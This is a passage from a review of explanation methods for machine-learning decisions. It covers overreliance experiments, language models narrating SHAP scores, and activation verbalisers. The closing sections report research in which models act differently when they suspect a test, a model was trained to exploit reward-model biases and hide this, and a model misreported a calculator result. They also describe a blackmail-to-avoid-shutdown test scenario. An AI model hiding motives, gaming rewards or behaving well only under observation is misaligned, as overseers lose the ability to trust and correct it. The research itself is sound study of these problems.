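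Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why earlier experiments found no benefit. In one, people estimated the calories in a photograph of a meal, and the explanation listed the ingredients. Adding up calories by ingredient is about as much work as judging the whole plate. Reading an explanation of the answer to a comprehension question can also take as much effort as reading the passage.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, however, people agreed with the system more often when it gave explanations. Effort alone does not account for this, because people who find an explanation too much trouble to read should behave as if it were not there. Some people probably took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent.

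### The maze experiments

To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, whose difficulty they could control. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. The explanation highlighted the AI's path, which crossed a wall when the AI was wrong.

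In the first study, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no difference in small ones (10 by 10). The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but did not find a clear one.

The second study gave participants the same faithful and complete explanation in a form that was harder to use. Instead of a highlighted path, they got a list of directions such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace square by square. They accepted significantly more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who got no explanation.

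The researchers then tried to make errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In a fourth study, they raised the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, and overreliance fell. In a fifth, people valued explanations more when the mazes were harder or the explanations were easier to follow.

These results are good evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance, but weaker evidence about explanation modules in use, because a path through a maze is an unusual explanation. Anyone who follows it to the exit without crossing a wall has proved that the answer is right. A list of the features that raised a fraud score doesn't prove that the score is right, however quickly an analyst can read the list. A heat map over a suspected lung lesion comes closer to such a proof.

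Another problem with the blue path is that the program has to identify where its own answer went wrong to colour it, and a program that could do this could try another exit instead. A warning about an unusual case, like the one in the apartment experiment, is more realistic because a program can detect that a case is unlike its training data without having the right answer.

### Simulated readers

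Experiments like these are slow and expensive, and each tests only a few designs. Two papers from 2026 use computer programs that imitate human readers, including their forgetfulness, to try to speed up the testing.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first listened to 20 students think aloud while they predicted a model's decisions, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. The students who saw feature attributions, shown as bars for and against each answer, all added up the bars roughly, often looking only at the largest. Others saw how important each feature was but not which answer it favored, and they used several methods. One was to learn patterns in the importance scores and ignore the wine's properties, which cannot work reliably because the same score can count for either answer. A few people got confused and gave up on the explanation.

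The researchers turned each method into a program with a limited memory. When the simulated reader sees a new wine, x, it recalls an earlier one, x′, with this strength:

S = e^(−α × d + A), where A = −λ × ln(t)

Here d is how different the two wines are, t is the time since the reader saw the earlier one, and α and λ control how much difference and time matter. If A falls below a threshold, the reader has forgotten the earlier wine. The probability that the reader answers "high quality" is the total memory strength of the high-quality wines they remember, divided by the total for all the wines they remember.

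With λ = 0.5, a wine seen 40 seconds ago counts half as much as an equally similar one seen 10 seconds ago. If the threshold is −2, the reader forgets every wine after about 55 seconds. A language model standing in for a human reader, as in the electricity experiment with SHAP, does not forget earlier cases this way as long as they are in its input.

The same researchers compared two forms of explanation in *Rules or Weights?* (2026). *Weights* are the numbers that each feature's value is multiplied by, and *rules* form a tree of yes-or-no conditions. In an experiment with 340 participants and 27,600 decisions, weights helped more with wine, where the features had roughly straight-line effects, while rules helped more with mushrooms, where the effects were not straight-line. People found rules much harder to remember than to read, and predicted less accurately once the rules were off the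 screen. As in the alien experiments, working out how to change a decision was harder than predicting one.

The simulated reader in this study chooses among methods by weighing the chance of a correct answer against the time each takes, much as the cost account would predict. It matched people's decisions better than standard machine-learning imitations did, and reproduced most of these findings. A designer could use it to discard bad layouts before testing the rest on people. Skipping the tests on people would be risky, because the methods came from small groups of university students looking at five or six features, and a fraud analyst with 111 features and years of experience may read quite differently.

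### Complex algorithms that people can predict

All these experiments make the explanation simpler or easier to read. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that an algorithm can be complex inside and still be easy to predict, provided it meets three conditions:

- **Available.** The idea behind the algorithm comes readily to mind.
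- **Compact.** People can think of it as a single idea.
- **Aligned.** People apply the idea in the same way as the algorithm.

Each of 1,250 participants saw political posts in the order chosen by one of 25 algorithms, without any explanation. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would have been right half the time. Participants were right 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% when it failed at least one. Accuracy for the two groups of algorithms did not overlap. It was 79.6% for the hardest algorithm to predict in the first group and 61.6% for the easiest in the second.

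One algorithm that met all three conditions used a neural network to rank posts by toxicity. Another, far simpler algorithm just counted words such as "I" and "my", but few people thought of this and their predictions were poor. An algorithm based on likes became unpredictable when the researchers added random noise to the like counts, because it no longer applied the idea as people would.

The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which conditions, and some of the failures were contrived, such as an algorithm that ranked posts by their share of odd digits. A fairer test would have independent judges classify algorithms that companies use. Still, the gap is too large to be explained by a few doubtful classifications.

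About 8% of all participants predicted correctly at least 80% of the time, even though their idea of the algorithm was mistaken or barely matched it. Someone who thinks an algorithm counts retweets when it actually counts likes will still predict well, because popular posts tend to have both. They would discover the mistake only from a post with many likes and few retweets. This is another reason to be careful with simulatability.

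Participants in this experiment received no explanations, so the results apply only indirectly to explanation modules. A module could make an idea available by naming it. For example, someone who learned that an algorithm counted first-person pronouns could probably predict its output at once. But naming the ideas would help much less if the algorithm mixed five unrelated ones, or if its criteria for "toxic" differed from the reader's.

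### What this implies for design

The experiments give fairly good support to the advice to show fewer items. Longer rule lists took longer to read, and people had the most trouble with the eight-feature visible model. But the experiments do not establish a best number, and American regulators' view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help applicants remains a guideline. Cutting too much can also do harm. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people needed fairly complete explanations to understand how a recommendation system worked.

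Whether readers already know the concepts in an explanation probably matters more than how many items it contains. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until a reader sees them as CIA, FBI and NSA, which turns nine items into three. This works only because the reader already knows those names. A new name is one more thing to learn, as the alien experiments showed. A lender would therefore do better to write "two missed payments since March" than to define a "recent delinquency index" and report its value.

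Contrast has a long history in philosophy and psychology but less experimental support here. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, drew on research into how people explain things to one another. People usually explain why one thing happened *instead of* another, as when a doctor says that a fever fits flu better than a cold. They also build explanations from a few simple steps. The paper recommends that modules do the same, and measures each piece of evidence by how much more likely it is under one answer than under the other:

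weight of evidence = log [P(evidence, if flu) ÷ P(evidence, if not flu)]

If fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it, a fever doubles the odds of flu. When one patient in ten has flu, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. The fever is evidence for flu, but the patient probably doesn't have it. Ten machine-learning practitioners tried a tool based on this method. Most could use it to answer questions, but some struggled with the starting odds. The study did not test the effect of contrast separately from the rest of the design. In one clinical experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong predictions when they saw contrasting explanations, so contrast is worth testing in a larger study.

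Showing details only on request is sensible but largely untested. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, because their participants did worse when they could see the numbers, but they did not test the idea. The practitioners in Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' study wanted to switch between views of an explanation, which at least suggests that such readers would use the option. MYCIN's WHY command showed details on request in the 1970s.

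If the details are hidden until people ask for them, some people will not ask, since even a single key press may put them off, as research on expert systems found. Anything that should change the decision, such as a warning that the case is unusual, therefore has to be visible from the start. There is more direct evidence for showing that warning, and for asking people for their own estimate before they see the model's, than for hiding the details. However, that evidence comes only from people pricing apartments they were not going to buy.

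## Language models that turn scores into prose

A list of SHAP values helps only readers who know what the numbers measure, and Kaur and colleagues found that few data scientists could describe SHAP charts accurately. One remedy is to add a language model to the explanation module. An attribution method such as SHAP scores the features, and the language model then writes a paragraph from the scores. It takes no part in the decision and usually has only the scores, the data for the case and a short description of the features.

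### From table to paragraph

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, built a system with a Narrator that writes the text and a Grader that scores it. Both use the language model GPT-4o. In their example, a model has predicted the price of a house. SHAP scores the house's features, and the system keeps only the largest scores:

| Feature | Value | Contribution to the predicted price |
|---|---|---|
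| Living area | 2,090 sq ft | +$16,382.07 |
| Second floor | 983 sq ft | +$16,216.99 |

The Narrator receives these rows along with a sentence on what the model predicts, a note on how to read the format and a few sample texts in the style the system's owner prefers. It writes that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400 and that "the presence of a second floor with 983 square feet adds approximately $16,200". The Grader then scores this text by comparing it with the rows. If the score is too low, the system can show an ordinary chart instead.

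The numbers in the sentence are correct, but the wording changes their meaning. SHAP attributes $16,216.99 of the difference between this house's predicted price and the average prediction to the size of the second floor. The owner of a bungalow could easily read the sentence as an estimate of how much building a second floor would add to the price, which SHAP does not provide.

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) presents XAIstories, which gives GPT-4 the SHAP table and asks for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made its prediction. The prompt also states whether the prediction was correct. A bank refusing a loan could not supply that information, because nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid.

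*Narrative* has become a technical term for such texts. According to *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a narrative links the features to the decision by cause and effect, whereas a description only restates the scores. SHAP supplies the scores but not the causes, so the language model has to add them. One of Zytek and colleagues' sample texts states that a child will probably fail a class, partly because "we have seen that male students tend to be more likely to fail". The SHAP table shows only that being male lowered this child's predicted chance of passing.

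### Checking the text against the scores

Explingo's Grader is a language model that rates the accuracy of written explanations. While developing it, Zytek and colleagues found that it regularly missed errors of direction, such as "raised" for "lowered", when the numbers were right. They added explicit instructions to the prompt to correct this.

*How good is my story?* (2024) introduced a more mechanical check, which He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, turned into a system that corrects its own texts:

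1. A language model reads the text and records three things about each feature: its *rank* in order of importance, its *sign* (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and its *value* for this case.
2. An ordinary program compares these entries with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches.
3. The language model that writes the texts receives the list and revises the text, and the check starts again.

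Rank, sign and value each get their own score:

accuracy = (entries that match the table or are missing from the text) ÷ (all features checked)

In one example, the text covers the four features that most affected a prediction about a student's exam. It gives 5 instead of 4 for how often the student goes out, describes the negative effect of weekend drinking as positive, and swaps the ranks of going out and past failures. One of the four signs and one of the four values are wrong, so those scores are 75% each. The rank score is 50% because the swap misplaces two features.

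He and Martens started with 100 texts by a DeepSeek model, deliberately choosing the worst of four batches. The check found errors in 31 of them, mostly in the ranking. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both checker and writer, two revisions reduced the number of faulty texts from 30 to 3. Claude's initial count was one lower because the extraction step can make mistakes. When the researchers added another language model to improve the flow, 28 texts were still faulty after two revisions. The added model sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which broke the ranking, or reversing an effect to fit common sense.

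The writing model also made this last mistake on its own. For one student, SHAP showed that a *lack* of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the text described it as a disadvantage. A developer would want to know about this odd pattern, because it might be a fault in the model or the data. The text replaced it with a more believable account, and the check caught the error only because the sign was wrong.

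An invented cause can go undetected if it matches the direction of a feature's effect. Another of He and Martens' models predicts whether a football team will include the man of the match. One team had committed 22 fouls, which lowered its predicted chances, and the generated text describes the fouls as "likely reflecting a lack of discipline that may have disrupted their rhythm". Another version of the text, which ranks the features more clearly, adds that the fouls may have made a bad impression. Both explanations may be true of football, but nothing in the SHAP table shows that the model's prediction depended on discipline or impressions.

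*How good is my story?* tried to assess such additions by their *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. When He and Martens repeated this, the differences were too small to interpret. Even a better version would probably not solve the problem, since an invented story can be plausible.

A text can also pass the check despite omissions. It can describe a student's absences as "many" without giving the number, or cover four features and leave out a fifth that mattered almost as much. The check measures accuracy against the SHAP table, so if a shortcut in the SHAP calculation has produced misleading scores, a text that repeats them exactly still counts as 100% accurate.

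### Who found the prose clearer

Martens and colleagues tested XAIstories in four surveys. More than 90% of the general audience found the SHAP stories convincing, and 83% of data scientists said they would probably use them to explain predictions to non-specialists. Some of the stories explained incorrect predictions. A convincing story of this kind is useful if it helps the reader see why the model was wrong, but harmful if it persuades her that the model was right. The survey question did not distinguish between these cases.

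One survey used photographs that a model had misclassified. A program blurred each object in turn to find one whose blurring changed the classification, and GPT-4 wrote a story about why that object mattered. The 82 participants first wrote their own two-line explanations. More than three quarters found GPT-4's version at least as convincing as their own, and GPT-4 produced it in a tenth of the time. But both sets of explanations were guesses, because neither the participants nor GPT-4 could see inside the model.

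The best evidence that prose helps people comes from the fourth survey, whose questions had right answers. Participants played a bank employee and saw some credit decisions with a SHAP chart and others with a story. For example, they had to choose the best one-sentence summary of a decision or work out how a change in two features was likely to affect it. Their answers were correct significantly more often with the stories.

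Part of this gain may come from shorter explanations. The language model had to explain only the most important features, whereas SHAP gives a number to every feature, often dozens. A chart of the top four might also have helped. The question about changed features is also risky because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values alone may not determine the answer. A story can make readers more likely to give the expected answer even if that answer is not a reliable guide to the model.

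For the clinical system NEURON, a language model did the rating. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, predict whether patients in intensive care with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Their module combines SHAP scores with the patient's notes, a medical terminology and a hand-made list of clinical thresholds, and a language model writes an explanation from all of it. A different language model scored this text and a plain-text version of the SHAP scores from 0 to 1:

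| Quality | SHAP scores as text | NEURON's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Medically plausible | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Useful | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Helps the reader make sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | **0.558** | **0.807** |

No clinician took part, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan a study with clinicians. The averages come from 30 repetitions with the same patient data, so they show how much the texts and ratings vary from run to run but not how well NEURON does with other patients. Both versions were text, so the comparison cannot show that prose is better than numbers. NEURON's version could also use the notes and thresholds, which may account for most of its lead. Ratings for faithfulness, the one quality that extra medical knowledge should not improve, hardly differed between the two versions.

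That knowledge also makes it harder to tell what the text is about. NEURON's sample explanation ends by linking poor kidney results to heart and kidney disease and recommending closer monitoring. The advice may be medically sound, but a doctor cannot tell from the closing paragraph how much of it describes the model's reasoning. Wick and Thompson's REX had the same weakness in 1989, though it worked from a fixed body of knowledge. In some runs with a smaller language model, NEURON's text stated that the patient was receiving two heart drugs, dobutamine and dopamine, when the data showed that the patient was receiving neither.

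### A test of usefulness

Lukassen and colleagues published the most direct test of whether such texts help with a task in May 2026. Their decision system forecasts a French household's weekly electricity consumption from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. For the week of 9 November 2009, SHAP produced these contributions:

| Source | Kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|
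| Base value | 177.4 |
| Time of year | +24.0 |
| Consumption six weeks earlier | −13.5 |
| Consumption one week earlier | −11.8 |
| Six other features | −0.7 |
| **Forecast** | **175.4** |

GPT-4o turned the full table into six short points. The main numbers are right, but in one point it wrote that the season raised the forecast "slightly", although the season had the largest effect. In another it wrote that the reader can reasonably trust the forecast and should allow a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours. The household used 208.2 kilowatt-hours, almost 33 more than the forecast.

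The researchers had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write texts for 60 test weeks. In an earlier study, texts from the same process had scored above 4 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence. The same two language models then played the readers, with instructions to act like someone with little background in statistics. They made 2,730 judgments across five experiments. Readers had the SHAP values in every condition shown here:

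| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes with new inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal week as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an altered week as unreliable | 30.0% | **15.0%** |

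In the fourth task, the texts accompanied only the five earlier weeks. None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide enough to allow a modest benefit from the texts. The results also vary a good deal by chance. Readers with a text had the same kinds of information and the same task in the first two experiments, yet they were right 39.2% of the time in one and 47.9% in the other.

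Judging the size of the error may have been too hard. The error was "medium" in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always gave that answer would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than readers were in either experiment.

#### The placebo texts

A *placebo explanation* looks like an explanation but has no bearing on the case. Lukassen and colleagues gave readers the text for a different week as a placebo. Readers were right 45.8% of the time with the placebo, about the same as with the real text or no text.

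Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The average was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Only the increase with the real text was significant, but the two texts did not differ significantly. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence rose because a text was present, whatever its content. Their conclusion fits the numbers and is a little alarming, because a placebo would normally quote a different forecast from the one the reader saw.

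The effect was small and inconsistent, though. In the first experiment, confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.81 when readers received the SHAP values and the model's past accuracy. The further rise to 3.92 when they also received a text was not significant. In the third and fourth experiments, the texts made no significant difference to confidence. The study's summary reports that the texts inflate confidence, which makes the effect sound more general than it was.

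#### Unusual inputs

The last experiment produced the clearest result. The researchers changed the recent consumption figures to be impossibly low in the cold months and impossibly high in the warm ones. They reran the forecast and SHAP, and the language models wrote new texts from the results. Readers had to say whether each forecast was reliable.

They recognised only 30% of the altered weeks as unreliable without a text, and only 15% with one. The texts described the new SHAP values as if nothing were wrong. An accuracy check on rank, sign and value would not have helped, because a text can match the table perfectly even when the table describes a nonsensical forecast.

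The instructions to the writers may have contributed. The writers had to explain how much the reader could trust the forecast, and the instructions included the model's average error on ordinary weeks. Lukassen and colleagues recommend a separate warning about unusual inputs, preferably before the text, similar to the one that helped people in the apartment-price experiments.

### What the study can show about people

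The study's main limitation is that it used language models instead of human readers. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be misled even more, because fluent writing tends to influence them. But people might also benefit more, since the prose is meant for readers who cannot interpret a table of SHAP values. The prose adds little for a language model, which can process the table as easily as a paragraph.

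Stories improved people's answers in the survey by Martens and colleagues, but this does not really contradict the study by Lukassen and colleagues. Most of the survey's questions with known answers tested whether people had understood an explanation, while the study mainly tested whether readers could judge a forecast. Someone can understand why a model predicts low consumption without knowing whether the prediction is right.

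Experiments have had mixed results on whether people rate placebo explanations lower than real ones. The fraud analysts gave fake explanations lower ratings, but they were professionals who knew what fraud looks like. Lukassen and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which users found placebo explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on. A good next experiment would show people a SHAP chart, a real text explanation or a text about another case, and include some cases where the decision system is wrong.

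### Asking the deciding model for its reasons

If a language model makes the decision itself, a lender can skip the first stage and ask it to explain the decision. The explanation is then not backed by any measurement unless someone makes one separately. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) reports such measurements for four small open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. The models estimated the chance that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan or that a finance worker's licence would lapse.

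The researchers calculated SHAP values for 250 cases from each dataset. They classed a feature's effect as positive if its SHAP values tended to rise as the feature increased, negative if they tended to fall, and neutral if the correlation was close to zero. They then asked each model whether the feature's effect was positive, negative or neutral. Random guessing would match the measured effect a third of the time.

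| Model | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, answer with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

The models were often wrong even about the features that affected their own estimates most. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on the features' names. A word such as "profit" or "liabilities" suggests an effect, whether or not the feature has that effect on the model's estimates.

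The test was somewhat unfair to the models because the question concerned a feature's impact on "the classification task" and did not mention the model's own estimates or any particular case. The question was also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy data, the "positive" outcome was bankruptcy, so an answer that called high profits positive may have meant that they are good for the company. For loans, the positive outcome was repayment, so the two readings usually coincide. When the four models gave reasons, agreement across them was 52% for loans and 36% for bankruptcy. Some of the models' apparent inability to describe their own estimates may therefore be due to the question's wording.

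In a companion study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three small models about loan repayment and found a milder mismatch. All three answered that a high debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, and the SHAP values for two of them matched this answer. For the third, Gemma, the SHAP values showed that at high ratios, more debt raised its estimate that the borrower would repay. Gemma's stated reason would therefore mislead an applicant about how it had assessed her, even though the reason would be sensible financial advice.

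These results do not establish how well larger models explain themselves. Mayne and colleagues tested self-explanations of specific decisions and found that they helped observers. For a lender, the practical advantage of the two-stage design is that it produces a table someone can check the text against. The same method could work for a language model that decides on loans, but it would take a lot of computation. AlMarri and colleagues estimate that measuring the attributions for one application with 21 features takes about 440 runs of the model. The language model's write-up could still contain a made-up cause for each attribution.

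## Modules that put a model's internal states into words

When a language model assesses a loan application, the lender can ask it for its reasons or measure how each part of the application affected its answer. The stated reasons may be wrong, as Gemma's were when it described how debt affected its estimates. Measurements of inputs and outputs miss anything the model detected that didn't change its answer. Developers sometimes need this information, because a model that detects signs of a safety test might behave well for that reason, and its answers would look the same as those of a model that behaves well anyway.

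The missing information may still be inside the model. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*, which later layers use to produce the output. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each activation has 3,584 numbers, and nobody can read them directly. Several research groups have therefore built explanation modules that describe an activation in English.

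### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model that uses another model's activations to answer questions, such as which language a text is in or whether the other model has noticed that it is being tested. To train an oracle, researchers need activations for which they already know some answers. For example, they might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations during the conversation, and train the oracle to answer that the model will bring up quantum mechanics.

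Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found them unreliable. Simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one invented a rationale about memorable brand names.

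A question can also give away the expected answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents a user as Russian, the oracle can answer "yes" without using the activation. She also has to suspect that the model represents the user this way before she can ask.

### The round trip

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In May 2026 they introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which needs neither questions nor known answers. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time. The module has two parts, both made from copies of the *target model*, the model that the researchers want to understand. Training repeats four steps:

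1. Run a text through the target model and record the activation h for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. Give h to the *verbaliser*, a copy of the target model with a fixed instruction to describe it. The activation takes the place of one word in the instruction. The verbaliser writes a description, z, of four or five short passages.
3. Give z to the *reconstructor*, a copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from. It never sees h. From the text alone it produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
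4. Compare ĥ with h, and adjust both copies to bring the two closer together.

The quantity that training reduces, the *loss*, is an average over many activations and descriptions:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The double bars with the square mean subtracting the lists number by number, squaring the differences and adding them up. All activations are first scaled to the same length.

The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the correct answer, which for each text is the original activation h. The verbaliser has no correct text to copy, so it learns by *reinforcement learning*. It tries different descriptions and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's output is to h.

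To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstructor produced 0.8 and 0.6. The squared error would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If that were also the average error, and the activations' average squared distance from h̄ were 0.4, the FVE would be 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.4 = 0.8.

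### Why the text is in English, and why it need not be true

The verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model, which has never received an activation as input in place of a word, so its first descriptions are nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. They then train the verbaliser to produce these texts from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

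This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty during this stage discourages the verbaliser from straying too far from its earlier way of writing. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became gibberish while the FVE rose.

That result follows from the loss, which compares two lists of numbers and contains no term for the text between them. The loss therefore doesn't penalise gibberish or false statements if the reconstructor can decode them. If the verbaliser wrote "cats" for every passage about dogs and "dogs" for every passage about cats, the reconstructor would learn the swap and could do as well as before, but every description would mislead its human reader. A program can at least compare a narrated attribution with the SHAP table, whereas an activation contains nothing readable to compare the description with.

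The FVE is also a poor guide to which module is more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their modules on things an activation probably encodes, such as a user's occupation when the context implies it. The module for Claude Opus 4.6 did best on four of five such tests, although its FVE was lower throughout than those of the modules for two smaller Claude models. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Within each training run, test scores improved as the FVE rose, but in some cases only slightly. On one classification test, the Opus module went from 83% to 86%.

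### From Russian replies to faulty training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Anthropic's researchers used the module to find out why.

In one conversation, a user who wrote entirely in English mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. They suggested that the model strongly represented the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was really Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

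They then counted the language names in the descriptions from five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the language of the eventual reply came up persistently, long before the model wrote anything in it, and other foreign languages hardly came up at all. This makes it unlikely that the verbaliser just tends to mention foreign languages.

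A model that infers a user's "real" language from such thin evidence has probably been rewarded for doing so. The researchers guessed that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English for the training data and left the replies untranslated. A model trained on such pairs would learn that an English prompt can call for a Russian answer, and would learn to predict the reply's language from subtle signs of the writer's origin. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

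The descriptions were useful here, even if no single sentence in them was reliable. They led from one suspicious word to how the model represented the user, and then to a kind of fault anyone could look for in the data. Searching for English prompts with replies in other languages might have found the same examples, so the module was helpful but perhaps not necessary. Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would be a stronger test of the cause than finding them.

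### Suspicions of being tested

Anthropic also uses the module to look for *evaluation awareness*, when a model represents its situation as a test. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Claude declined to blackmail him and did not mention a test, but one of the module's descriptions read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

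To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and had a language model judge whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that these descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations.

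Nobody can directly check whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. They rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests, and pushed the model's activations towards or away from the pattern associated with being told about a test. The measure moved as expected, except in some of the rewritten tests, where it hardly moved.

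It also missed some obvious cases. In the blackmail test, the descriptions indicated suspicion of a test less often than Claude openly stated it. This is partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long response, but descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks did not mention a test either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one test with another, which seems right, since a low score is weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

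### An audit for a hidden motive

To test whether the module helps an auditor, Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. They had given it documents about a fictitious study of 52 biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because one of the biases favoured it.

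The auditor, another language model, had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the module but not the training data, and in less than 3% without the module, even when it had other tools for inspecting activations. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found descriptions that labelled the chocolate as a known reward-model bias.

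This is an improvement, although the auditor still failed more than five times out of six. The module helped little in finding additional odd behaviours. When the auditor could search the documents that contained the fictitious study, it usually found the study almost at once and gained nothing from the module. The choice of layer also mattered, as modules trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

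The method needs a lot of computation, which limits how widely auditors can use it. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The finished verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a conversation is impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

### What the developers checked

Training could produce a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote descriptions in ways that should destroy one and measured how well the reconstructor performed on the results. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE considerably, but that also removes information. The text therefore seems to carry most of its information in its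 ordinary meaning, though they expect that enough further training would eventually produce a code.

The quality of the writing declined steadily during training. The verbaliser also made many false claims about the text that the target model had read, and the rate of these *confabulations* stayed roughly flat during training. They are usually related to the text's subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of annals that the passage did not mention.

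The descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about details. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% about specific details. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The developers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and look for other evidence before trusting a conclusion.

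The researchers followed this advice when Opus 4.6 misreported a calculator's output. They had rigged the calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of the model's internal states suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the calculator's result. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account.

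All these error rates are for claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading the input. The developers acknowledge that they have measured only claims that can be checked this way. Claims about the model's internal states, such as that it "plans to deceive", might be wrong more or less often.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might write a sensible description from what it already knows rather than from the internal states it is given. Similarly, REX could justify an expert system's conclusion with reasoning the system had never used.

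Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) first raised this objection in September 2025, before Anthropic published its method. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, they tested two earlier modules. *Patchscopes* inserts an activation into a language model without special training, and *LIT* is a trained activation oracle. Both had done well on questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of Llama, an open language model, the same questions and the original text, but no activations. It answered 64% correctly, the same as LIT, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. Good scores on these questions therefore do not show that a module has learned anything from an activation that was not already in the text.

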